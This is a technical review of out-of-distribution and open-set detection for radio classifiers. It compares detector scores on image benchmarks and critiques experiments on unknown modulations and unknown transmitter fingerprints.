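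The Mahalanobis score is right both times, but only because it uses the correct means and variances. If the engineer had overestimated the standard deviation of the first feature as 5, B would score 0.64 and look more familiar than the known signal.

### Reconstruction error and training with outliers

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds it. Engineers train it on known signals only and use the rebuilding error as the score:

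S_reconstruction = ‖x − x̂‖²

where x̂ is the rebuilt signal. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi use the average of the same error over the I and Q samples. The method needs no class labels but does need a second network. It assumes that a network trained to rebuild known signals will do badly on others, which can fail if it learns a compression that works for many waveforms.

In radio, noise also raises the reconstruction error, because the autoencoder can't reproduce random noise that its compressed code leaves out. Suppose all inputs are scaled to an energy of one, and the autoencoder rebuilds the transmitted part of a known signal perfectly but none of the noise. The score is then the noise's share of the energy, which is 0.50 at an SNR of 0 dB and 0.01 at 20 dB. An unknown signal at 20 dB with 30% of its transmitted energy missing from the reconstruction scores about 0.31, so it looks more familiar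 than the known signal at 0 dB.

Outlier exposure changes the classifier's training. Alongside the labelled examples, engineers supply outliers that belong to no class and minimise

loss = −log p(y | x) − λ (1/K) Σ_c log p(c | x_out)

The first term trains the network to give a known input x its correct label y. The second term, weighted by λ, is smallest when the network gives an outlier x_out a probability of 1/K for every class. After training, the ordinary softmax score serves as the detector. The method needs no extra computation in operation, but it relies on future unknown inputs resembling the chosen outliers.

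OpenOOD v1.5 shows that the benefit of outlier exposure can depend on how closely the training outliers resemble the test images. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 0.803 to 0.883 for object photographs, but only from 0.778 to 0.814 for digits, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the outliers' similarity to one of the object test datasets. With a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, outlier exposure slightly reduced the AUROC on the less similar test images, from 0.901 to 0.890.

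Some training methods, such as LogitNorm, use no outliers. LogitNorm scales the logit vector to a fixed length during training, so the network can't lower its loss just by making all its logits larger. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it reached an AUROC of 0.923 on object photographs and 0.967 on the other images, higher than every post-hoc detector in the comparison. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the best post-hoc detectors did better than LogitNorm.

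### Feature shaping

Energy misranked signal B because one large feature produced a large logit. ReAct limits this effect by clipping each feature at a cutoff c before the last layer computes the logits:

g(h) = min(h, c)

The energy score then uses the new logits. Clipping at 7 raises B's energy score from −10.00 to −7.01, which is still below the known signal's −6.13. Clipping at 5 gives −5.05 for B and −5.31 for the known signal, so the order is correct. However, B's features have become (5, 2), the same as those of an average QPSK signal after clipping. ReAct depends on a well-chosen cutoff and on unfamiliar inputs producing more of these spikes than known ones across hundreds or thousands of features.

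VRA, short for variational rectified activation, also suppresses small features. It sets those below a lower cutoff to zero, shifts the middle range by a constant and clips the rest. PLF, a piecewise linear function, is more flexible:

- g(h) = y₀ + (y₁ − y₀)h/h₁, for h from 0 to h₁
- g(h) = y₂ + m₁(h − h₁), for h from h₁ to h₂
- g(h) = y₂ + m₁(h₂ − h₁) + m₂(h − h₂), for h above h₂

It has seven adjustable parameters and can jump from y₁ to y₂ at h₁. When m₂ is negative, the largest features contribute less than moderately large ones.

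Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive such curves from assumptions about the unknown data. They treat the shaped feature h̃ as random and choose its distribution, given h, to minimise

L = −D + α [I(h; h̃) − β I(h̃; Y)]

D measures how far apart the shaped features of known and unknown inputs are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. I is mutual information, the amount that can be learned about one variable from another, and Y is the label that marks an input as known or unknown. The bracketed term is an information bottleneck, which penalises keeping details of h but rewards keeping those that help tell known from unknown inputs. The constants α and β set the weights.

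A simple case shows why the penalty is necessary. Let h̃ be W times h plus Gaussian noise, with all standard deviations equal to 1 and the known and unknown means 1 apart. Then D = W²/(1 + W²), which rises towards 1 as W grows, so no finite W maximizes D alone. The mutual information I(h; h̃) = ½ log(1 + W²) grows without limit, so the penalty on it eventually outweighs the gain in D from increasing W.

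For the full problem, Mondal and colleagues assume that the features are independent and that known features are Gaussian, and find the best average curve numerically. If the unknown features are also Gaussian, the curve rises and then flattens when α is large, like ReAct's, but bends downwards at high values when α is small. If the unknown features follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the curve is zero for small values and flattens for large ones, like VRA's.

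The figures for the Laplace case suggest why. Near zero, the known and unknown densities are 0.60 and 0.50, so a small feature is weak evidence either way and the detector loses little by discarding it. At a value of 3, the unknown density is over a thousand times the known one, so knowing that the feature is large is useful, but knowing its exact size adds little.

The theory matches ReAct and VRA only in general shape, and the match depends on the independence assumption. Real features are often correlated, and the Mahalanobis score uses those correlations. The optimal features also contained some randomness in every simulation Mondal and colleagues ran, but their detector uses only the average curve. Still, the theory explains why a shaping function that works on one kind of unknown input can fail on another.

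PLF can approximate the curves for all the distributions Mondal and colleagues studied, but it has seven parameters that need to be set. They search for the values that give the highest AUROC on a tuning set of known and unknown images. Radio engineers may have no suitable unknown signals for this tuning. A method called SHOT tries to solve that problem by withholding some of the training classes.

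### Near and far unknowns

*OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, divided OOD data into near and far. Near OOD data differ from the known data only in their classes, while far OOD data also look obviously different. For CIFAR-10, the near images are photographs of other objects, and the far images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

The 2023 results in the table below are now mainly a historical baseline, but they compare many of the methods on the same networks. ASH sets small activations to zero and may rescale the others. All values are AUROCs.

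| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.802 | 0.829 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
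| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| OpenMax | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.764 | 0.795 | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

The nearest-neighbour detector had the best near-OOD result of any post-hoc detector on CIFAR-10, but fell below the softmax baseline on ImageNet's near-OOD data. ASH was best on both ImageNet tests but far behind the baseline on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis score did little better than chance on ImageNet's near-OOD data, with an AUROC of 0.554. Subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data raised this to 0.770.

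On ImageNet, every detector in the table did much better on far data than on near data, partly because of how the two groups were defined. ImageNet's classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues couldn't easily group the unknown datasets by meaning, so they grouped them by how difficult they were to detect. On CIFAR-100, where they grouped the data by content, the softmax and energy scores did slightly better on near images than on far ones, which shows that a large visible difference doesn't guarantee easy detection.

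Zhang and colleagues also ran tests in which altered images of known classes, such as blurred or redrawn ones, counted as known. The softmax baseline's AUROC on near-OOD ImageNet data fell from 0.760 to 0.608. Detectors tended to flag the altered images as unknown, which is a fault if the classifier still labels them correctly. But this classifier often mislabeled them, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 54% when they were included.

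### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks have not settled how detectors rank. In an extended 2026 version of their paper, Mondal and colleagues ranked more than 20 detectors by average AUROC on the OpenOOD data. PLF came third on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, second on the ImageNet subset and first on the full ImageNet, making it the only detector in the top three on all four. Its lead over ASH on the full ImageNet was only 0.003. For ImageNet, one dataset supplied both the tuning images and other images used in the test, so these results don't show how PLF would perform after tuning on a poor sample of unknown data.

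The choice of network can matter more than the choice of detector. VRA averaged an AUROC of 0.886 over eight unknown datasets with a convolutional ResNet-50, but only 0.357 with a vision transformer, which is much worse than guessing. PLF fell less, from 0.894 to 0.811. VRA likely fell further because this transformer's features can be negative, whereas ReAct and VRA were designed for the non-negative features that a ReLU produces.

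The best detector can differ even between networks with the same architecture. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes tests of 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. No detector was best for every training method.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its test images from ImageNet's validation set, which removes the differences between separately collected datasets. On this benchmark, the OpenOOD ranking of detectors on ImageNet largely reverses. A score from the Mahalanobis family was best, or within 2.3 points of the best, for every network, and detectors that reshape activations or weights were the weakest group. The lowest FPR95 for any combination of network and detector was 64.4%. The network that did best on other datasets averaged an FPR95 of 21.2% on them and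 65.0% on this one.

Part of detectors' success on other benchmarks may therefore come from recognising the dataset. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) tested this on 11 ImageNet networks and 6 CIFAR-100 architectures by comparing the usual protocol with one that holds out the target OOD dataset. The reported gains shrank under the stricter protocol, and no single dataset caused the effect. Errors in test sets can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that cleaning 11 popular OOD datasets lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%.

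A detector that does well on average can still fail badly on some kinds of image. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tested detectors on CLIP, a network that is trained on images and captions and can classify images without further training. Of the 17 kinds of image tested, every detector had an FPR95 of at least 89% on at least one.

### From photographs to I/Q samples

The formulas for post-hoc scores apply directly to radio classifiers because they use only features, logits or gradients. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi apply ReAct, VRA and PLF to a ResNet-18 that filters I/Q samples along time instead of pixels across an image. The rankings of scores on image benchmarks are much less likely to hold for radio. The image results also give reason to compare several scores on the network that will actually be used, to include unknown signals that resemble the known ones, and to tune and test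 on different unknown sources.

Radio classifiers often have between ten and thirty classes, which is closer to the number in CIFAR-10 than in ImageNet. This might favour nearest neighbours or a training method such as LogitNorm over ASH. But the image datasets differ in many other ways, so this is only a reason to try those methods first.

Image benchmarks have no SNR. Mondal and colleagues added Gaussian noise to known ImageNet images and treated the results as OOD data. The noise produced more large spikes in the features and pushed many features towards small values. But a radio receiver routinely picks up known signals at low SNR, and a modulation classifier may still label them correctly. If noise halves the features of the known signal in the worked example, from (6, 4) to (3, 2), its energy score rises from −6.13 to −3.31, close to the −3.05 of unknown signal A, although QPSK is still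 the top class. ReAct and VRA carry a related risk. Their designers tuned them with images of pure Gaussian noise as the unknown data, and a radio detector tuned this way could learn to flag weak signals instead of unfamiliar ones.

Image benchmarks also don't include the effects of a radio channel. For example, a change in carrier phase rotates every I/Q sample by the same angle. A rotation of 180 degrees reverses the sign of every sample, which moves the input as far from the original as an input of equal energy can be, even though the modulation is unchanged. A distance score can work despite such rotations only if training has made the features insensitive to phase. The problem is harder for fingerprinting networks, because a network that is insensitive to too many small changes may also be insensitive to the hardware differences that identify a device.

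Differences in receiver hardware can inflate radio results, just as dataset differences inflate image results. A fair test of new-class detection therefore needs known and unknown transmissions recorded with the same receiver, at similar SNRs and through similar channels.

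## Experiments with unknown modulations and waveforms

### The label an unknown modulation receives

Without a detector, a modulation classifier labels an unknown signal as the known class it most resembles. In *Class Information Guided Reconstruction for Automatic Modulation Open-Set Recognition*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe how a military operator can then mistake an unknown threat for a familiar one and rely on defences that don't suit it.

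A single statistic of the signal's amplitude gives an idea of which labels to expect. Take one sample y per symbol and compute

κ = E|y|⁴ / (E|y|²)²

where E is the average. QPSK has κ = 1 because all its points have the same amplitude. The value is 1.32 for 16-QAM, 1.38 for 64-QAM and 2 for pure Gaussian noise. A classifier that knew only QPSK and 16-QAM, and relied on κ alone, would label 64-QAM as 16-QAM.

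Noise makes the modulations harder to tell apart. If r is the SNR as a plain ratio and κ₀ is the value without noise, then

κ = 2 − (2 − κ₀) · (r / (1 + r))²

| SNR | QPSK | 16-QAM | 64-QAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1.02 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| 10 dB | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.49 |
| 0 dB | 1.75 | 1.83 | 1.85 |
| −10 dB | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Short windows make similar modulations even harder to tell apart. Even without noise, the κ of 16 random 16-QAM symbols typically varies by about 0.12 from one window to the next, twice the gap between 16-QAM and 64-QAM. A network uses many more features than κ, but it computes them from the same few symbols.

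Confidence in a wrong label can rise with SNR. Suppose two known transmitters always send the waveforms u₁ and u₂, and an unknown one sends v, which is slightly closer to u₁. In Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the logarithm of the correct odds for the first transmitter over the second averages

(‖v − u₂‖² − ‖v − u₁‖²) / (2s²)

The log-odds of the predicted class grow in proportion to the linear SNR. If they are 0.5 at 0 dB, they are 5 at 10 dB, and the confidence rises from 0.62 to 0.99. A threshold on confidence can therefore flag weak known signals while accepting strong unknown ones.

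An unprotected classifier gets every unknown signal wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of known signals in the test set. If six of ten equally common modulations are known, that limit is 60% at any SNR. A detector's accuracy on such a test means little without this figure for comparison, because a detector that never flags anything also scores 60%.

### Six known and four unknown modulations

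Shi, Davaslioglu and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for RF Signal Classification in Unknown and Dynamic Spectrum Environments*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They used ten of the modulations in RadioML 2016.10a and grouped them by the type of user that might transmit them:

- in-network users, who share the band: QPSK, 8PSK and CPFSK
- out-network users, who have priority: AM-SSB, AM-DSB and GFSK
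- jammers: 16-QAM, 64-QAM, 4-PAM and WBFM (wideband FM)

A convolutional network learned to classify windows of 128 I/Q samples as one of these three types or "idle". Its accuracy was 0.906 at 0 dB and peaked at 0.951 at 14 dB. Shi and colleagues report an average of 0.934 across all SNRs, but this equals the mean of the ten values they list from 0 to 18 dB. The dataset also includes ten lower SNR levels, from −20 to −2 dB.

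Shi and colleagues then treated the jammers' four modulations as unknown. Their first detector passes a signal through the network's convolutional layers and measures the Mahalanobis distance between the resulting features and those of known signals, using a single mean and covariance for all six known modulations together. They estimate the mean and covariance with the minimum covariance determinant method, which uses the most compact subset of the data so that stray points have little influence. The detector labels a signal unknown if its features fall outside an ellipse around the mean. Because this ellipse also covers the gaps between the six modulations' features, the detector will accept an unknown modulation whose features fall in one of those gaps.

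The accuracy, over known and unknown signals together, barely changed with SNR:

| SNR (dB) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.822 | 0.814 | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.845 | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.844 | 0.839 |

Errors between 0 and 18 dB probably come more from overlap between the features of known and unknown modulations than from noise. If noise were the main cause, accuracy should improve much more across this range. As an example of overlap, classifiers often confuse WBFM with AM-DSB on this dataset, and the experiment treats one as unknown and the other as known.

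The results also depend on a setting called contamination, the share of the training data that falls outside the ellipse. Shi and colleagues chose 0.15 because it maximised the lower of the accuracies on known and unknown signals. All the training signals were known, so this setting implies a false-alarm rate of about 15%, three times the 5% at which FPR95 is measured.

Shi and colleagues used the jamming signals to choose the contamination value, which an engineer facing a previously unseen jammer couldn't do. Yet they call their test a worst case, because knowing something about the jammer would help the detector.

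The experiment by Shi and colleagues may have a second leak. They froze the classifier and reused its convolutional layers, but they don't state that they first retrained it without the jammers' modulations. If they used the original classifier, its features were already trained to separate those signals from the rest.

Their second detector uses k-means clustering, which divides feature vectors into two groups by repeatedly assigning each vector to the nearer centre and then recomputing the centres. It accepted all the known signals and caught most of the unknown ones, with an average accuracy of 0.88. This average is higher than the ellipse's, but the detector may be worse for security because it may miss more unknown signals. It caught 70% of them if the average weights the six known and four unknown modulations equally, or 76% if it gives known and unknown signals equal weight. The ellipse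 probably caught around 84%, since its setting roughly balances accuracy on known and unknown signals.

Clustering also needs a batch that contains both kinds of signal. If everything in the batch is known, k-means still divides it in two.

### What to do with a flagged signal

Flagging a signal is often only the first step. Huang and colleagues note that detecting an abnormal modulation can help engineers locate a fault quickly. Shi and colleagues suggest that users record the unknown signal and share a new label for it, after which the classifier has to learn the new class.

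Simple retraining can ruin the classifier. Shi and colleagues taught a network five modulations and then trained it on three new ones alone. Its accuracy on the first five fell to 0.37. They reduced this forgetting with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the settings that mattered most for the old classes:

L = L_new + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

L_new is the ordinary training loss on the new modulations, θ_i is one of the network's weights, and F_i measures how much the old task depends on that weight. A weight with a large F_i stays close to its old value, while the others can change freely. This avoids storing all the old recordings. Shi and colleagues also count this as a security benefit, because an attacker who breaks into the device can't take the recordings and train a copy of the classifier.

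Two known signals can also combine into an unfamiliar one, such as when an in-network user and a jammer transmit at once. Shi and colleagues separated such mixtures with independent component analysis, which estimates components that are as statistically independent as possible, and then classified each component. Accuracy ranged from 0.820 to 0.857 between 0 and 18 dB, again with no clear trend. The method normally needs at least as many different mixtures as sources, so it suits a two-antenna receiver better than a single-antenna one.

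### Making the known classes more compact

An unknown modulation is easier to reject if each known class occupies a small region of the feature space. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Open Set Modulation Recognition Based on Dual-Channel LSTM Model*, trained for this directly. Their network is an LSTM, which reads a signal one time step at a time and carries a memory forward. One channel receives the I and Q values and the other receives amplitude and phase. The training loss is

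L = −Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i) + (λ/2) Σ_i ‖h_i − c_{y_i}‖²

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second, the centre loss, pulls the features h_i of each example towards the centre c of its class. Guo and colleagues set λ to 0.1. After training, they fit a Weibull distribution to the 1,000 largest distances and use it to move part of each logit to an "unknown" class, as OpenMax does.

When trained on all eleven modulations of RadioML 2016.10a, the network averaged 90.2% accuracy from 0 to 18 dB. For the open-set tests, Guo and colleagues trained on some of the modulations and tested on all of them, using several splits. They report a 14.2% improvement over an ordinary softmax classifier, which cannot reject signals. Fitting the Weibull distribution without the centre loss worked clearly worse, which suggests that compact classes help.

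The 14.2% figure is hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues count the new method as correct when it calls a known signal unknown, provided the ordinary classifier mislabelled that signal. Suppose a hypothetical test has 1,000 known signals, of which the classifier mislabels 100, and 500 unknown ones. The classifier's accuracy is 900/1,500, or 60%. A method that flagged only the 100 mislabelled signals would raise this to 67% without detecting any unknown modulations.

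Withholding a doubtful label can be useful, but it isn't the same as recognising a new modulation. Guo and colleagues claim only that their method recognises some of the unknown types. They show that unknown modulations form their own clusters, centred away from the known ones, in a version of the network with just two features. This is encouraging, but they made that version for plotting and didn't measure its performance.

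Compact classes are harder to learn when there are few examples. The FSOS-AMC method of Zhang and colleagues is designed for this case, with only a handful of labelled signals per modulation. It represents each class by a prototype, which in such methods is usually the average of the features of the class's examples. The network trains on many small tasks, each with few examples, so that it learns features that work when examples are scarce.

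A small calculation shows why the problem is difficult. Suppose each of m features varies independently around its class mean with standard deviation s, and the prototype is the average of n examples. The squared distance from a new signal of the same class to the prototype then averages

m s² (1 + 1/n)

With 100 examples per class, the distance from a known signal to its class prototype is only 1% more than the distance to the true class mean. With five examples it is 20% more, and with one it is double. Known signals then look less familiar simply because the prototype is inaccurate.

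FSOS-AMC adds amplitude, phase and power spectral density (how the signal's power is spread over frequency) to the I/Q samples. Zhang and colleagues report that, in simulations with multipath fading, it had a higher AUROC and higher accuracy on both known and unknown modulations than the methods they compared it with, including at low SNR.

### Detection by reconstruction

Liu's FOOD, short for "feature representation for OOD detection", combines classification and detection in one network. Liu built it by modifying a variational autoencoder. In the standard version, an encoder turns an input x into a mean and a variance for each number in a short code z. A decoder then rebuilds x from a random draw of z. Apart from constants that weight the two terms, training minimises

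‖x − x̂‖² + KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second measures how far the distribution of the code, q(z | x), is from a standard Gaussian, and it keeps the codes of known signals in a compact region. Liu points out that an autoencoder is only guaranteed to work well on its training data, so a large reconstruction error can reveal an unfamiliar signal.

Liu tested FOOD on both modulation recognition and transmitter classification, and reports that it detects OOD data effectively while matching the accuracy of a standard convolutional classifier. Matching that accuracy matters because FOOD requires a new network, which could easily have made classification less accurate. But accuracy on known signals doesn't measure how many of them the detector would wrongly flag, or how many unknown signals it would miss.

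Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also use reconstruction, but they apply it to the modulation inside radar pulses and concentrate on noise. They criticise detectors that use the least typical known examples to decide where a class ends. One such method, intra-class splitting, divides each class's training examples into typical and atypical ones and places the boundary between them. An atypical photograph may show an odd-looking object, but an atypical radio signal is usually just a noisy one, so the detector learns to reject known modulations at low SNR.

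Their own method has three stages:

1. A short-time Fourier transform cuts the signal into short windows and finds the frequencies in each. The result is an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other.
2. A denoising network called Restormer cleans up the image. During training, it learns to turn noisy images into their noise-free originals.
3. An autoencoder rebuilds the cleaned image with the help of a vector for each known class. A known signal should match one of these vectors and come out well, while an unknown one should match none and come out badly.

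The detector flags signals with a large reconstruction error. Another term in the training loss increases the mutual information between the code and the class and reduces it between the code and the input, so the code should keep what identifies the modulation and discard other variation. This idea is similar to the information bottleneck that Mondal and colleagues use to derive feature-shaping curves.

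Denoising is meant to make reconstruction scores less sensitive to noise. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that the method outperformed other open-set methods on simulated and real signals, especially at low SNR and when a large share of the classes was unknown.

However, the denoiser learns from known modulations, so it may make an unknown signal look more like a known one before the autoencoder receives it. Training also requires noise-free originals, which simulators can produce but receivers can't, so how well the denoiser works on real signals depends on how realistic the simulation is.

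### Unknown waveforms that differ from all the known ones

The highest detection figures come from a test with unusually distinctive unknown signals. Fredieu, Martone and Buehrer (2021), in *Open-set Classification of Common Waveforms Using A Deep Feed-forward Network*, trained a classifier on seven broad types of waveform:

- single-carrier transmission
- SC-FDMA, a variant of single-carrier transmission that lets several users share a band
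- OFDM, which spreads data over many narrow subcarriers
- linear frequency modulation, a radar waveform whose frequency rises or falls steadily
- AM
- FM
- phase-coded pulses, also a radar waveform

All the signals were simulated, with SNRs from −20 to 20 dB, fading, and errors in frequency, phase and I/Q balance. The network receives the strengths of 65,536 frequency components of each signal and reduces them to 32 features.

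Each known class has its own isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the data at random values of random features. An unusual point tends to end up alone after a few splits, while a point in a dense cluster needs many. The standard score is

S_forest = 2^(−L/c)

where L is the average number of splits needed and c is the average for ordinary data, about 10.2 for a tree built from 256 examples. A point that needs 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that needs only 4 scores 0.76.

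The test set contained 2,800 known signals and 800 unknown ones, either Bluetooth Low Energy transmissions or white noise. The forests reached about 98% accuracy on known and unknown signals across the whole SNR range. Support vector machines, an older method that draws a boundary around the known data, accepted about 95% of known signals but identified at most 63% of unknown ones. Noise affected classification of the known waveforms much more than it affected the forests' detection of unknown signals. Classification accuracy was 83.2% at −10 dB and 94.7% at −5 dB.

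Noise affected detection less than classification, which may be because no unknown signal in the test was closely related to a known one. Most classification errors were between OFDM and SC-FDMA, which are closely related. The Bluetooth signals were 2 MHz wide and sampled at 125 MHz, while the known signals were 25 to 100 MHz wide and mostly sampled at 100 MHz. The forests could have recognised the narrow bandwidth, or even the different sampling rate, without learning anything that would help them reject an unfamiliar wideband waveform.

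At −20 dB, noise makes up 99% of the power in a known signal, so telling that signal apart from pure white noise requires finding a very weak pattern. The long input probably helps, since it holds 512 times as many frequency components as a RadioML window has samples.

It is also unclear how well the complete system would do. Fredieu and colleagues give two incompatible rules for combining the seven forests. When describing the method, they treat a signal as known only if all seven forests accept it, but in their conclusion they require only one to accept it. The second rule makes more sense, because a forest trained on FM should reject OFDM. But the 98% is an average over individual forests. If each wrongly accepted 2% of unknown signals, and their errors were independent, 13% of unknown signals would get past at least one forest. They report that the forests rejected every unknown signal,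 which suggests that these signals were easier to reject than the average implies.

Longer observation can help with weak signals in another way. *Spectrum Sensing and Signal Classification*, a master's thesis by Zhou (2023), describes a method based on OOD detection that includes a voting step. In simulations at −14 dB, where noise is 25 times as powerful as the signal, the method achieved 100% accuracy in spectrum sensing (working out whether anyone is transmitting) and 97.7% in signal classification.

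If a classifier labels each window correctly 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 windows is correct 98% of the time. But windows from one transmission usually share a channel, so their errors are rarely independent. Zhou's two accuracies also don't measure how often the method would reject a modulation outside its training set.

### Newer approaches from 2025 and 2026

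Researchers have recently tried to reduce dependence on labelled data or a fixed list of trained classes. *Enhancing Automatic Modulation Recognition With a Reconstruction-Driven Vision Transformer Under Limited Labels* (2025) describes FOSSP, a method by Feng and colleagues that first trains a network on unlabelled signals. The method uses a contrastive loss, which generally brings together the features of altered copies of the same signal and pushes those of different signals apart. It also generates synthetic unknown signals for training.

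This resembles outlier exposure but does not require collecting real outliers. It still depends on the training outliers resembling the new modulation, which is hard to check before that modulation appears.

*Seeing Radio* (2026) uses vision-language models, which process images and text together, to classify pictures of signals. In one experiment, the researchers withheld 4, 8 or 16 randomly chosen modulations from training but kept their names on the list of possible answers. With a picture that combined time and frequency information, accuracy fell from 89.55% with nothing withheld to 78.90% with 16 withheld. With only a spectrogram, which shows frequency over time, it fell from 76.10% to 68.15%.

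*Seeing Radio* describes this as an open-set test, but it measures whether the model can name withheld modulations, not whether it can reject unknown ones. The model can name a withheld modulation correctly because the name is on its list of options. It would also assign a listed name to a signal whose modulation isn't on the list, so a receiver would need a separate detector for such signals.

### How the choice of unknown classes affects the results

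The experiments with the most complete figures used different signals and different ways of counting, so the last column below does not rank them. The fourth column gives the accuracy of a system that classifies every known signal correctly but never flags any input as unknown.

| Experiment | Known and unknown classes | SNR | Accuracy with no flagging | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, ellipse | 6 known and 4 unknown modulations | 0 to 18 dB | 60% | 81% to 85% |
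| Shi and colleagues, k-means | same | not broken down | 60% | 88% |
| Guo and colleagues | several splits of 11 modulations | 0 to 18 dB for the closed-set figure | depends on the split | 14.2% improvement over softmax |
| Fredieu and colleagues | 7 known waveforms; Bluetooth and white noise unknown | −20 to 20 dB | 78% | about 98% |

Simulation has an advantage for this kind of test because every modulation in a dataset such as RadioML 2016.10a passes through the same simulated channel and receiver. Fredieu and colleagues gave up part of this advantage by using a different sampling rate for Bluetooth.

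But the researchers also decide which classes are unknown, and that choice can affect the results more than the detector does. Shi and colleagues tested only one of the 210 ways to choose four unknown modulations from ten. They put 16-QAM and 64-QAM on the same side of the split, so the detector never had to separate the pair that differs so little in the κ example. *Seeing Radio* withholds classes at random, which at least prevents researchers from choosing a convenient split. It would be even more useful to report results for each unknown modulation, including the one that is hardest to detect.

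Averages over SNR cause a similar problem. Suppose one detector catches 95% of unknown signals at the ten SNR levels from 0 to 18 dB and 5% at the ten levels below. Another catches 50% at every level. Both average 50%, but the first is much more useful for strong signals and almost useless for weak ones.

False alarms can be just as uneven across SNR levels. With 20 equally common levels, a detector can meet a 5% limit on false alarms by flagging every known signal at −20 dB and none at the other 19 levels. It would then reject every transmission from the most distant users. A separate threshold for each range of SNR would prevent this, provided the receiver can estimate the SNR of a signal it may never have encountered.

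## Over-the-air recordings of unknown transmitters

An unknown transmitter is usually harder to detect than an unknown modulation, because modulations differ by design, while radios of the same model differ only by small manufacturing flaws. Simulation also helps less, since researchers would have to invent those flaws themselves, so most of the evidence comes from recordings of real devices.

### How hardware leaves a fingerprint

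Cai, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Open Set RF Fingerprinting Identification*, describe a received signal as

y(t) = h(t) \* G(x(t)) + n(t)

Here x is the waveform the transmitter is supposed to send, G is the distortion its hardware adds (the fingerprint), h is the channel and n is noise.

Several parts of a transmitter distort its signal. If the circuit for the Q component amplifies 2% more than the circuit for I, the QPSK point (1, 1) leaves the antenna as (1, 1.02). A power amplifier tends to compress the strongest parts of the signal. An 868 MHz oscillator with an error of one part per million is off by 868 Hz, which rotates the constellation by about 312 degrees every millisecond.

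The frequency error is easy to measure but drifts with temperature, so Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove it before classification in *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer*. Cai and colleagues also remove it.

A closed-set classifier assigns every possible fingerprint to one of the authorised devices. Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric (2020), in *Open Set Wireless Transmitter Authorization*, explain that it therefore assigns a new device to the nearest class. Suppose a classifier relies only on the gain difference between I and Q, which is 1% for device A and 3% for device B. It labels everything above 2% as B, including a rogue device at 2.4% and another at 10%, which resembles neither A nor B. Either rogue device may then receive B's privileges without having tried to imitate B.

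### Early studies with large numbers of devices

*Finding a 'New' Needle in the Haystack* (Gritsenko, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested detection on Wi-Fi signals and on ADS-B, the messages in which aircraft broadcast their status. The networks learned to recognise 50, 250 or 500 authorised devices from 141 transmissions per device. The test added one transmission from each of roughly 540 unknown Wi-Fi devices or 460 unknown aircraft transmitters.

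The method cuts a transmission into slices of a few hundred samples, classifies every slice and takes a majority vote. It flags the transmission as new if the share of slices assigned to the winning device and the network's confidence in those slices are both low. Each authorised device has its own thresholds, which come from its training data.

With 500 authorised Wi-Fi devices, the better of two networks detected 80% of the new devices. Adding the detector reduced the share of authorised transmissions labelled correctly from 61% to 49%, so at least 12% of authorised transmissions triggered false alarms. For ADS-B, it detected 76% of the new devices, and the share labelled correctly fell from 90% to 80%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Gritsenko and colleagues tried 20 combinations of statistics for the thresholds and scores, then reported the one that did best on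 the test devices.

Hanna and colleagues had more control over their recordings. They recorded 163 Wi-Fi transmitters on five days in an indoor testbed, a grid of radios one metre apart, using one receiver near the centre. Each input was the first 256 samples of a packet, which contain the preamble. The transmitted data in these samples are the same every time, so the network doesn't have to separate the transmitter's fingerprint from the message.

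They also measured how much the choice of devices affects the result. For each of ten random draws of 10 authorised and 63 rogue devices, they trained the same detector ten times. The median accuracy differed by up to 9 percentage points between draws. Retraining on the same devices changed the accuracy much less, with the middle half of the results spanning at most 3 points. A researcher who tests only one draw could therefore report a good or bad result by luck.

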